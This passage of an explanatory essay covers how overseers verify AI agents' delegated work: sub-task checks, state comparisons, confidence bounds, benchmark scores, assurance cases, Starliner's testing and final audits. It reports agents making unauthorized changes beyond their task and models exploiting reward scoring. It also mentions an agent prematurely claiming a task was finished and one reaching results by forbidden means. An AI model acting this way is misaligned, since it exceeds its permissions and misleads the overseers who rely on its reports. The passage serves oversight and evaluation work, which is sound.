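A complete record of sub-tasks leaves out anything else the agent did. While importing the file, it may also have created a test patient, turned off a warning and emailed the supplier. The five check marks would look the same whether or not it had done these things.

A listed action can also have an effect that nobody listed. In Ritchie and colleagues' subscription review, the agent cancelled a cheap tool and broke an integration. The integration worked before the review began, so it was a link from the initial state, and the cancellation threatened it. Ritchie and colleagues also show how a tool in use can look unused. An agent notices that most of a tool's activity comes from service accounts, which are logins for programs, but then compares only the human logins. Both examples are illustrations, not observed runs, but the mistake is plausible.

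*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents take actions that the user did not authorize. It tested 11 language models from around the start of 2026 on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal and a separate set of permitted changes. A program extracts every successful change from the log and replays the changes on a copy of the initial state to check whether the agent reached the goal. It then checks for changes outside the permitted set. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that sends the reply but also comments on the linked internal ticket reaches the goal but fails the second check.

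The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure is raised by 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. In these tasks, the agent was supposed to ask before changing anything. They set no goal that a run could miss, so every run counted as successful. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorized change.

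The published percentages also imply that about 35% of the runs that missed the goal contained an unauthorized change. This is unsurprising, since replying to the wrong email, for example, is both a failure and an unauthorized action. So meeting a clear goal is some evidence that the agent stayed within its permissions, but about one successful run in 25 still contained an unauthorized change, which is a lot for an agent that handles hundreds of requests. The tasks contained deliberate traps, though, so ordinary office work may produce fewer violations.

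A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made such changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Violations were about twice as common in tasks with linked records, such as a recurring meeting or a customer email with a related ticket, as in tasks with isolated records or outside recipients. The clinic's appointments, patients and phone numbers are linked in the same way.

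This check tests whether the agent had permission to act, not whether the action caused harm. If the manager had authorized the agent to cancel the subscription, the cancellation would pass even though it broke the integration. Someone has to look at the state of the world afterwards to find that damage.

AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, checks the resulting state. *SWE-Shift* (2026) summarizes its check as "expected and allowed database differences". This check can reveal a change that no sub-task mentions, because it examines the database rather than the agent's report. Many programming benchmarks check less of the resulting state. According to *SWE-Shift*, SWE-bench checks that previously passing tests still pass, so damage outside those tests can go unnoticed. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) likewise criticizes evaluations of coding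 agents for often reducing the work to whether the agent resolved the issue, which leaves collateral damage poorly specified.

A database comparison can also miss differences that affect what happens later. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) re-examined 71 failed AppWorld runs and found two end states that the check accepted but which behaved differently afterwards. The same request to the same app gave different results because the comparison left out the state of the random number generator. The difference disappeared once the researchers aligned the generators. Random numbers hardly matter to the clinic, but other hidden state does. For example, two copies of the new system could hold identical appointments while only one has already marked next week's reminders as sent. An overseer has to choose which parts of the state to compare based on what will happen next, and the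 paper doesn't establish a general way to do this.

### The final recheck

The recheck starts before the work does, because the overseer needs a copy of the initial state. It then has four steps:

1. List each result that a later step or the parent task relies on, including conditions that were true from the start.
2. After the last sub-task, check every item on the list again, even those that passed earlier.
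3. Compare the final state with the saved copy, and sort the differences into expected, allowed and unexplained.
4. Trace each unexplained difference to whoever made it, and ask what else depends on the thing that changed.

For the clinic, the list might look like this:

| Result | How long the reminders need it | Last check |
|---|---|---|
| Each coming appointment is in the new system | Until its reminder goes out | Look up appointments from the front desk's diary |
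| Each appointment has its patient number | Until its reminder goes out | Search for appointments with an empty number field |
| Each patient has a phone number on file | As long as the patient has appointments | Compare the phone numbers with the saved copy |
| Reminders are on | As long as the clinic uses them | Look at the setting |

Searching for empty number fields takes a minute and would reveal the damage from the clean-up. Because the reminders go out over several weeks, the manager should repeat the search from time to time, especially after an update or another clean-up.

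The comparison should also cover the old system. None of the five steps was supposed to change it, so if a copy from Thursday noon differs from the system at closing time on Friday, something happened that the plan did not allow for. If the comparison shows 37 new bookings and six changed times, the manager has found the late bookings without having to anticipate them. In the new system, the 1,240 added appointments are expected and the import log entries are allowed, but a warning that somebody turned off is unexplained, and the manager should ask the agent about it.

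Neither comparison will show effects outside the two systems, such as the agent's email to the supplier or the accounts office's broken spreadsheet. To find these, the manager can look through the agent's sent messages and ask the people who use the patient data whether anything has stopped working.

A repair made after the recheck, such as restoring the patient numbers, is a new step and may undo results that had already passed, so the manager then has to go through the list again.

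## Calculating confidence in the parent task

Even after a careful final recheck, the manager can't be certain that the parent task succeeded, because every check is sometimes wrong and the list may omit something nobody thought of. A simple formula adds up these doubts and shows which matters most.

### An upper limit on the chance of failure

If the parent task failed, either at least one sub-task was not really complete, or all of them were complete and the parent failed anyway. The chance that at least one of several things happened is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. So, with C for "all the checks passed":

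P(¬G given C) ≤ P(¬s1 given C) + ... + P(¬sn given C) + P(s1 ∧ ... ∧ sn ∧ ¬G given C)

Each sub-task has one term, the chance that it is incomplete even though its check passed. That chance depends on how reliably the agent does that kind of work and how often the check misses a fault. The last term, the insufficiency risk, covers missing steps, false background assumptions and results that a later step undid.

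In the clinic's original move, the manager could have brought the first five terms close to zero by verifying every step on Friday evening. The last term would have stayed close to 1, because the front desk was open on Friday and somebody was almost certain to book.

The sum can overstate the risk because it counts a job twice if two of its sub-tasks are incomplete, and it counts every incomplete sub-task as a failure of the parent, even one that the parent didn't need. But the sum is still an upper limit on the risk whether or not the sub-tasks tend to fail together, so the manager doesn't have to know if they do.

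### A plan with 20 sub-tasks

Suppose the clinic now replaces the rest of its software. The agent splits the job into four parts (patient records, prescriptions, billing and staff rotas) and each part into five sub-tasks, for 20 sub-tasks in total. It completes each sub-task with probability 0.95. A check passes 99% of complete sub-tasks and wrongly passes 10% of incomplete ones.

Out of 10,000 such sub-tasks, the agent completes 9,500, and 9,405 of these pass the check. Of the 500 incomplete ones, 50 pass. A sub-task that passed is therefore complete with probability 9,405/9,455, or 0.9947.

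If the sub-tasks and their checks are all independent of each other, the probability that all 20 are complete is 0.9947²⁰, or 0.90. Without any checks it would be 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The checks make this difference by rejecting most jobs. Of 1,000 jobs, about 326 pass all 20 checks at the first attempt, and 293 of those are complete. (If the agent then repairs a rejected sub-task, the same figures apply only if the repair is as good as a fresh attempt. An agent that keeps adjusting its work until the check passes deserves less confidence.)

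The plan also contains five decompositions, one of the job into four parts and one of each part into five sub-tasks. Suppose the manager thinks each decomposition has a 0.98 probability of being sufficient. If these probabilities are independent too, the probability that all five are sufficient is 0.98⁵, which is also about 0.90. If any insufficient decomposition makes the parent task fail, the probability that the parent task succeeded is 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.81.

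The additive limit gives nearly the same answer without assuming independence. The 20 sub-tasks contribute 20 × 0.0053 = 0.106 and the five decompositions contribute 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, so the chance of failure is at most 0.206 and the chance of success at least 0.79.

Perfect checking of the sub-tasks would raise the estimate only from 0.81 to 0.90, because it would not reduce the doubt about the decompositions.

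### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption | All needed sub-tasks complete | Parent task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| No checks | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| A second, independent check of each sub-task | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| A second check that misses half of what the first missed | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| A second check with the same blind spots | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Incomplete sub-tasks always occur together | 0.99 | 0.90 |
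| Only 15 of the 20 sub-tasks are needed | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A second check is useful to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. If a program confirms that every patient record has a date of birth, running it again or running another program that looks for the same thing adds nothing. A nurse who compares some records with the paper files may find dates that are present but wrong. A check by a second copy of the same AI model is probably more useful than repeating the program's check but less useful than the nurse's.

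Extra checks also cause more false alarms. The share of perfectly completed jobs that fail at least one check rises from 18% with one check per sub-task to 33% with two independent checks per sub-task.

Correlated failures raise the estimate because the same number of incomplete sub-tasks spoils fewer jobs. Across 100 such jobs, about 11 of the 2,000 sub-tasks pass despite being incomplete. If they belong to 11 different jobs, 11 jobs are spoiled. If the agent worked in the practice copy of the software throughout one job, all 11 may belong to that job, and the other 99 jobs are fine. An overseer who finds one bad sub-task should therefore suspect the others in the same job, especially those that the agent did in the same session or with the same tool.

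This holds only if each sub-task's own probability stays the same. It does not apply to two checks with the same blind spots.

Unneeded sub-tasks, such as comparing record counts in the clinic's first move, make the estimate too low. The manager can leave them out of the calculation but still require the agent to do them.

Halving the doubt about each decomposition, from 0.02 to 0.01, raises the parent's probability from 0.81 to 0.86. The manager might achieve this by spending an afternoon looking for ways the plan could fail, which may well take less work than adding 20 good checks.

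### What a benchmark's partial score means

Many benchmarks for AI agents report both the share of tasks an agent completed and a partial score based on the share of checkpoints it passed. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from the first half of 2026 on 106 tasks in real business software, such as accounting and customer-management programs. The models with an overall checkpoint score passed 23% to 44% of the checkpoints, weighted by importance, but every model completed fewer than 4% of the tasks.

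Shi and colleagues explain the gap by noting that an agent that passes each of N checkpoints independently with probability p passes all of them with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.95 and N = 12, this is 0.54. They note that a typical task has 10 to 20 checkpoints and that the agents' pass rates are far below 0.95, and call near-zero completion "a mathematical inevitability".

Their own results don't fit the formula very well. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest checkpoint score, 43.9%. With ten checkpoints per task, the formula gives a completion rate of 0.03%, or about one task in 3,800. The model completed four of 106 tasks, or 3.8%, which is about what the formula would give for four checkpoints per task. Checkpoint scores are weighted, so they aren't exactly pass rates, but this can hardly explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

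Part of the explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. The average score was 65% on tasks with at most six checkpoints and 27% on tasks with 18 or more. At 65%, an agent would pass six independent checkpoints about 7.5% of the time, while at 27% it would practically never pass 18. The few completed tasks are therefore likelier to be short ones, which an overall average hides. The falling score also shows that p is not constant. (Tasks with more checkpoints also tended to involve more programs and more steps, so the number of checkpoints may not be what made them hard.)

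Checkpoints within a task also fail together, but the formula would treat their failures as independent. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to bill a company called Arcturus Digital. It entered the name of the contact person, Elena Vasquez, and the accounting program created a customer record for her instead of the company. The agent attached the invoices and the payment to that record, so the check for the customer failed, as did four later checks for the company's invoices, payment and balance. The customer check was worth one point out of 33, but the mistake lost the agent ten points.

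*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. On 140 tasks that each involve several Mac applications, GPT-5.4 passed 64.1% of the checkpoints and completed 48.6% of the tasks, using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The tasks average 4.1 checkpoints, and the formula predicts about 16% completion for a task of that length. Even if every task had only two checkpoints, the minimum in this set, the formula would predict only 41%. So no mix of task lengths can make these results fit the assumption that each checkpoint is an independent trial with the same probability of success.

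Most of GPT-5.4's partial score of 64.1% comes from tasks it finished, and it passed about 30% of the checkpoints on the rest. Claude Opus 4.7's partial score of 43.9% on *SaaS-Bench* comes almost entirely from tasks it didn't finish. An overseer who wants finished tasks would therefore learn little from comparing these scores. Comparing the completion rates, 48.6% and 3.8%, would be more useful, allowing for the difference in difficulty.

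Both benchmarks define a task as completed when all its checkpoints pass, so a run cannot pass every checkpoint and still fail. The gaps therefore show that agents often fail at least one sub-task in a list, but they are not evidence that the list was insufficient. To measure insufficiency, researchers have to use some other method to judge the results of runs that passed every listed check.

The formula is still useful for an agent that is already close to perfect, mainly because it shows that small improvements on each step add up. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the chance of passing 12 independent checkpoints from 0.54 to 0.89.

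### What partial scores are good for

A partial score can distinguish agents that tie under all-or-nothing scoring. Two versions of the model UI-TARS each completed 1.4% of the multi-application tasks in *MacAgentBench*, but one passed 12.9% of the checkpoints and the other 8.9%. A developer deciding which version to improve would want to know this difference, though an overseer who needs a finished job would probably use neither.

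An agent can score above zero without doing anything. Two models could not produce commands in the format that one of the agent programs required, so they did nothing, but they still scored 4.9% because some checkpoints test only that the agent left existing files and settings alone.

Scores from a single run are also unreliable. On one *SaaS-Bench* task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three attempts from the same starting state. An overseer needs many runs to estimate p for a particular kind of sub-task.

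*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses all-or-nothing scores for its main results because partial credit for each step may misjudge valid behaviour if the tests are incomplete. It reserves the detailed tests for studying individual cases. All-or-nothing scoring is sensible if the final test is sound, but one unfair item makes the agent fail the whole task instead of losing a fraction of the credit.

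Checkpoints are most useful for finding where runs go wrong. To test whether agents could reuse what they had found, *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave them a simulated security task in which they had to find a value, carry out other steps and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only five of 15 runs, which looks like poor memory.

According to the checkpoints, the model found the value in six of 15 runs and succeeded in five of those six. Its overall success rate is therefore 6/15 × 5/6 = 5/15. In nine of the ten failed runs, the model never found the value, so it had nothing to remember.

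In the failed runs that Shao and colleagues inspected, the agent kept trying to log in to one service instead of exploring the others through their web interfaces. To test whether this caused the failures, they told the agent which services were which. In 87 matched pairs of runs, it found the value 83 times with this hint and 57 times with an uninformative message of the same length. Across the whole study, there were 210 valid runs in which the agent had found the value and had either received a message or reached the point for one, and 205 of them went on to succeed.

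An overseer of this agent should therefore focus on the search and could almost ignore the later steps. But when Shao and colleagues repeated the study with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint had the opposite effect, and finding the value no longer reliably led to success. A clinic that switches to a newer agent should check again where its jobs fail instead of keeping the old list of risky steps.

### How engineers combine doubts

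Engineers who argue that a nuclear plant or an aircraft is safe do similar arithmetic. They write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that splits a main claim into subclaims and supports these with evidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the additive rule for subclaims the "sum of doubts", where a doubt is 1 minus the confidence in a claim. They also give an argument step a "sideclaim", a statement of the conditions for the step to be sound. For a decomposition, the sideclaim is that the subclaims are enough to establish the main claim.

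Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding the doubts or multiplying the confidences throughout an argument. They now consider both rules too conservative for general use, because they always produce very low confidence in the main claim, and the result barely reflects how the argument works. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had run into this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* when they applied both rules to part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its main claim required 99.3% confidence in each.

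The newer method chooses a rule according to how the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the rules with three claims that have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The last column applies each rule to delegated work:

| Rule | Result | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Add the doubts | 0.55 | All three sub-tasks are needed, and nobody knows how their failures are related |
| Multiply the confidences | 0.61 | All three are needed and are independent |
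| Multiply, taking each claim given the ones before it | 0.76 | All three are needed, and each builds on the last |
| Average the confidences | 0.85 | Each claim covers a separate, equally likely case |
| Take the highest confidence | 0.90 | Three checks of one sub-task cover the same ground |
| Multiply the doubts | 0.997 | Three independent checks support one sub-task |

(The third result uses 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third claims, given the earlier ones.)

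The same three confidences can thus support almost any conclusion from "little better than even" to "nearly certain". Averaging is the easiest rule to misuse. If three receptionists each move a third of the clinic's appointments, the average gives the confidence that a patient picked at random will get a reminder. Confidence that every patient will get one must be calculated with one of the first three rules instead.

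For a list of necessary sub-tasks, the old rules of adding doubts or multiplying confidences are therefore often right, even when they give low confidence in the parent task. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this for one of Barrett and colleagues' examples, a claim that a company takes a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company must detect a new kind of attack within one day, revise its safety argument within five more days and take the system offline within another day. The confidences in these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, which leaves no confidence in the claim, while multiplying the confidences gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product exact here because each figure already assumes that the previous step succeeded.

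When the dependencies are more complicated, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend drawing a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which facts affect the probability of which others. They cite Littlewood and Wright, who used one to combine software testing with formal verification. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own example, the software and the standard for judging its test results come from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the software may be wrong and still pass its tests. Two of the clinic's checks could share an error in the same way if an agent wrote both from an instruction it had misread.

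### Putting a number on sufficiency

Confidence in the sideclaim is a separate factor in the calculation. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing a program gives 95% confidence in a claim, and automated analysis gives 90% confidence in the same claim. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the engineer is only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the methods are adequately diverse and independent, the result falls to 89.5%. More evidence of the same kind could not raise it above 90%, just as better checks could not raise confidence in the 20-sub-task plan above 90%.

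Bloomfield (2024) uses another formula for doubt about a judgement. An engineer claims a certain failure rate and states how confident they are in that claim. The expected failure rate is then

(claimed rate × confidence) + (worst rate if the claim is wrong × doubt).

Suppose an engineer claims that a safety device fails once in 1,000 uses, and is 95% confident of this. In the worst case, the device fails every time if the engineer is wrong, and the expected failure rate is 0.001 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05, or about one in 20. Nearly all the risk comes from the 5% chance that the engineer's reasoning is wrong, so lowering the claimed rate to one in 10,000 would make almost no difference.

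Critics doubt that anyone can give such numbers meaning. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods for quantifying confidence, found counterexamples and warned about a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their own method escapes the counterexamples, but they accept that numbers can mislead. For example, managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, although engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather. Words can mislead too, as when decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

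Analysts can count doubts instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to write confidence as x|y, where y is the number of doubts the analyst has listed and x is the number resolved. A manager who thinks of two ways the plan could fail and deals with both scores 2|2, while one who thinks of ten and deals with nine scores 9|10 but has probably done much better work. The count is a useful record of progress, but it leaves out any doubts that nobody listed.

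Barrett and colleagues have language models estimate the probabilities using a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. They argue that this is easier to reproduce than asking human experts. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, particularly if all the models on the panel overlook the same thing. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but think the attempt leads to better safety arguments.

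The overseer could make a better estimate from past jobs, given enough of them. If a decomposition failed 2% of the time, an unbroken run of successes would become surprising only after about 150 jobs (0.98¹⁵⁰ is just under 0.05). Jobs would count only if every sub-task was truly complete and conditions were like the present ones. A company that processes refunds may have such a record, but a clinic that changes its software once in ten years will never have one.

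Bloomfield and Rushby estimate confidence in an argument numerically only after checking its logic and looking for objections. In their network example, they care less about the exact values than about how changing them affects the result. For the 20 sub-tasks, the manager can vary the estimated probability that each decomposition is sufficient. Lowering it from 0.98 to 0.90 reduces the probability that the parent task succeeded from 0.81 to 0.53, and even perfect checks of the sub-tasks would raise that only to 0.59. Nobody at the clinic has measured how likely a decomposition is to be sufficient, so the manager can't tell whether 0.81 or 0.53 is closer to the truth.

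## Testing the parent task directly

The manager can avoid much of that uncertainty by running an *end-to-end test*, which checks the parent task's success condition instead of its sub-tasks. In the clinic's first move, the manager would pick patients with upcoming appointments and look up the reminder the new system will send each of them.

The test works even if the manager doesn't know what might have gone wrong. A patient's reminder could be missing because the list lacked a step, because she booked in the old system after the export, or because the clean-up deleted her patient number. In each case the manager finds no reminder for her and can then look for the reason.

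Suppose the manager adds a sixth sub-task, t, "confirm that every patient with an upcoming appointment gets a correct reminder". If t counts as completed only when the confirmation is right, then t alone entails G, so the list is sufficient. In practice, the manager learns only that somebody ran a test and it passed, so the list is as reliable as that test.

An end-to-end test for the plan with 20 sub-tasks might pass 95% of successful jobs and wrongly pass 20% of failed ones. If the manager's estimate before the test is 0.81, then 810 of 1,000 such jobs have succeeded. About 770 of those pass, along with 38 of the 190 failed jobs, so a pass raises the estimate to 770/808, or 0.95. If the estimate before the test is 0.53, a pass raises it to 0.84. Perfect checks of the sub-tasks would have given 0.90 and 0.59, so even a test that wrongly passes some failed jobs can raise the estimate more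 than perfect sub-task checks, especially when the list of sub-tasks is doubtful.

The calculation assumes that the test catches 80% of the failures that got past the other checks. If the agent wrote both the list and the test from the same misunderstanding, the test may catch almost none of them. Tests can also be too narrow. In the clinic's first move, a trial reminder to one imported patient would arrive correctly even though the late bookings are missing.

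### Sampling the clinic's reminders

Suppose the old system holds 1,277 upcoming appointments at closing time on Friday. The agent exported 1,240 of them, and patients booked the other 37 after the export. Those 37 have no reminders in the new system, and six others have reminders for the wrong time because the patients rescheduled. So 43 reminders, or 3.4%, are missing or wrong.

The manager doesn't know this and picks 50 appointments at random. If a share p of the reminders is wrong, the chance that n random picks include no error is about (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 picks, this chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. A manager who finds no errors among 50 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 picks without an error. (A handy approximation for the limit is 3 divided by the number of picks.)

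The next table shows how often a sample would miss the clinic's 43 errors and how often it would miss a smaller fault affecting only one doctor's ten patients.

| Appointments checked, all correct | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of missing all 43 errors | Chance of missing a fault in one doctor's ten appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 17% | 67% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 44% |
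| 300 | 1.0% | Below 0.01% | 7% |

A sample of 50 would thus contain no wrong reminders about one time in six, even though the clinic's move failed. If the sample contains a wrong reminder, the manager can conclude without statistics that the move failed, because success requires correct reminders for every patient.

The sample must come from the old system or the front desk's diary, because a sample of the new system's scheduled reminders would miss every patient who has no reminder.

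A sample can't establish that every reminder is correct, or that reminders will stay correct after next month's software update. Comparing the scheduled text with the appointment also doesn't show that the message will reach the patient's phone. A program can make that comparison for all 1,277 appointments in seconds, so sampling may be unnecessary for it. The manager could then use the random sample for a check that takes a person's time, such as phoning 50 patients after their reminders were due and asking what they received.

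### Boeing's Starliner test flight

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew in December 2019, without a crew, and was supposed to dock with the station. NASA's March 2020 account describes three faults, including the timer fault that prevented the docking. The rocket sets the correct launch time in the last part of the countdown, but the capsule copied the time before then. After separating from the rocket, the capsule acted as if it were at a different point in the mission and missed an engine firing. Controllers had to command the firing by hand, and the capsule used so much fuel that it could not reach the station.

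Boeing had tested the software one phase at a time. According to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and the team thought separate tests were more logical. The joint simulation with the rocket's operator ended when the capsule separated. The missed firing was due about half an hour after lift-off, and Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said running the simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the fault.

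A longer run would not necessarily have exposed the second fault. Starliner's service module, which the capsule discards before re-entry, needs one map of its thrusters while attached and another after separation. Boeing had loaded only the map for the attached spacecraft, and without the other the discarded module could have hit the capsule. Boeing had tested this software with an emulator that simulated the controller, because the real one was away for engine tests, but the emulator also had the wrong map. So an end-to-end test also has to resemble real conditions.

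The third fault was radio interference that disrupted communication with the ground. Of 37 interruptions, 36 happened over northern Europe and Russia, so even a laboratory test that ran from launch to landing could easily have missed the interference.

NASA and Boeing's review team made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. According to NASA's release, reposted in *CST-100 Update* (2020), these included an end-to-end "run for record" before each flight, using as much of the flight hardware as possible. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) notes that Boeing had not done such a test before the 2019 flight. Kathy Lueders, who had managed NASA's commercial crew programme, told SpaceNews that the problems were "across interfaces", where separate tests of the segments are weakest.

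Boeing later ran these tests. According to SciTechDaily, the test for the next flight ran from 26 hours before the simulated launch through docking and landing. Before the first flight with astronauts, NASA and Boeing rehearsed the whole mission in a software laboratory. On that flight, in 2024, several thrusters failed, and the capsule was temporarily unable to fully control its movement before docking. The rehearsal had covered software, crew systems and operations teams, so it was poor evidence about whether the thrusters would work.

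### Why the sub-tasks still need checking

An end-to-end test can come too late. If nobody had looked at the thruster maps separately, that fault might have first shown up as a collision in space. Engineers found it during the flight, when the timer problem prompted them to review other parts of the software, and they sent up a correction before landing. Similarly, a check of one component kept the spacecraft on the ground in August 2021, when Boeing tested the propulsion valves before a launch attempt and 13 of 24 failed to open, as NASASpaceflight (2026) recounts.

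A mission can also succeed despite a fault that will matter later. Starliner's second flight, in May 2022, went largely to plan, although three thrusters failed. The result alone suggested that the propulsion system was sound. In February 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that the investigations of the two uncrewed flights had often stopped at the direct cause of a problem or accepted the problem as unexplained, and that some of the diagnoses were wrong.

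His criticism also shows that a failed test gives little information about what to fix. The clinic's manager can narrow this down by tracing the appointment of one patient who got no reminder. The appointment is missing from the new system, so the reminder setting is not at fault. It is also missing from the converted and exported files, but it is in the old system, which recorded the booking at ten on Friday morning. The export was correct when it ran, so the appointment was lost between two correctly completed steps.

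The manager can draw that conclusion only because someone has checked the steps. If every sub-task passed a good check and the end-to-end test failed, the most likely causes are a missing sub-task, a false assumption or interference, and repeating the same five steps wouldn't help. On a longer job, the manager can find the fault quickly by using copies of the data saved after each step. If there are 20 steps in a row and an error stays visible once it appears, the manager can check the copy from the middle, rule out the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat this on the remaining half to find the faulty step in at most five checks.

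The agent may also reach a correct result by forbidden means. If it fixed the missing reminders by sending the clinic's whole patient list to an outside messaging service, the problem would be visible only in the log.

### Rewarding steps or final answers

Researchers who train language models to reason have compared the same two kinds of check, rewarding a model either for a correct final answer (outcome rewards) or for each correct step (process rewards). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared them on the GSM8K school word problems. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on steps and needed less labelling. Sound reasoning, however, required feedback on the steps or a learned model that imitates such feedback. The best results reduced the share of right answers that contained a reasoning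 error from 14.0%, the previous best, to 3.4%. An overseer who saw only the answers could not have noticed that improvement.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had models choose among 1,860 attempted solutions to each of 500 competition problems. A model trained on people's judgements of each step chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, but training on step judgements also gave better results in a smaller controlled experiment.

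Later work returned to rewarding outcomes where a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model rewarded for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for individual steps. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek had also tried process rewards but found it hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and warned that models learn to exploit the scoring. Later that year, the company returned to checking the reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, because a right answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument and many proofs have no final number to compare. DeepSeek trained a model to find errors in complete proofs and used that model's grades as rewards.

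These results are about training, where a lucky answer is one of many thousands of answers. The clinic's manager has only one job to judge, so luck matters more and checking the steps is more useful.

The quality of the evidence may matter more than whether it concerns steps or results. In *StructAgent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model choose the best of five completed runs of a computer task. Its choices were near random or even harmful until it received details such as the spreadsheet's final cell values and the state of the page at each step.

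### Paying for a full inspection only when it is worth it

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study a customer who pays an AI provider by results but can't see which model the provider used, so the provider could secretly substitute a cheaper one. Under an adaptive contract, the customer first sees a cheap, rough signal about the work. The contract states in advance which signals lead to a more expensive, thorough inspection, how much the customer pays for each result of that inspection, and how much the customer pays if there is no inspection. The aim is to maximize the value of the work minus the payment and the cost of inspecting.

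In one experiment, Saig and colleagues used whether an answer had more than 250 characters as the cheap signal, and a human comparison with a GPT-4 answer as the full inspection. They assumed that a winning answer was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for those that won. This left the customer with an expected $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't adapt.

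The cheapest model in the experiment tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one, so short answers were more likely to deserve a reward. The contract directed inspections to the short answers because it was designed to make the better model worth using. An overseer trying to avoid accepting bad work would usually inspect the suspicious answers instead.

The best policy also depended on the cost of inspection. In an experiment with coding tasks, two tests provided the cheap signal, and a full inspection used a suite of eight. As inspections became more expensive, the best contract went from inspecting when both tests passed, to inspecting when both failed, to never inspecting. The experiment treated test results as independent. Real results often aren't, but Saig and colleagues report that simple policies remained best when they added correlation.

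Inspection sometimes costs as much as the customer would otherwise gain. In the paper's simplest example, good work is worth 2, costs the provider 1 to produce and costs another 1 to inspect, and the cheap signal reveals nothing. The customer ends up with zero whether or not the provider does good work. A manager in that position should look for a cheaper test before delegating the task.

An overseer can make a rougher version of this calculation. Suppose a full test costs $100 and would catch 80% of failures, and an undetected failure costs $3,000. Ignoring false alarms, the test is worth running if the chance of failure is above 100/(0.8 × 3,000), or about 4%. If the chance is 2% when a cheap check finds nothing suspicious and 30% when it finds something, the overseer should run the full test only when the cheap check finds something.

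A cheap signal can guide the decision to run a full test only if it responds to the failures that matter. The clinic's record counts matched despite the late bookings, so a manager who ordered a full test only when the counts differed would never have ordered one. The manager can also test some jobs at random, including those whose cheap signal shows no problem, to catch failures the signal misses. Saig and colleagues show that random inspection can reduce costs further. Without limits on payment, though, the customer could keep making inspections rarer and the promised rewards larger, beyond what any real budget could cover.

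### A final audit that follows the original request

StructAgent, Wu and colleagues' system for computer tasks, starts each task by having a language model write a list of milestones. A verifier marks a milestone complete only if it finds evidence. When the agent claims to have finished and the verifier agrees, a "Done-Auditor" makes a final check. Its instructions tell it to try to refute the verifier's approval and describe the checks on the milestone list as "ONE LLM's guess at success". If the list conflicts with the user's own words, the auditor must follow the user's words and reject the work.

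In one task, the agent had to fill in a spreadsheet with the host cities of three conferences from 2013 to 2019. It claimed to be done after filling in 8 of the 21 cities. The auditor rejected the claim, and the agent went on to fill in all 21. The required number was clear from the request, so a fresh look at the spreadsheet was enough to show that the task was unfinished.

The audit is limited because it relies on the milestone list and the evidence that the verifier accepted. Like Ma and colleagues' auditor, it also normally runs on the same model as the agent whose work it reviews. In a test on 354 runs, the verifier recognized 81% of the successful ones. But the published scores imply that only about 72% of the runs it accepted had succeeded, which leaves many failures for the auditor to catch.

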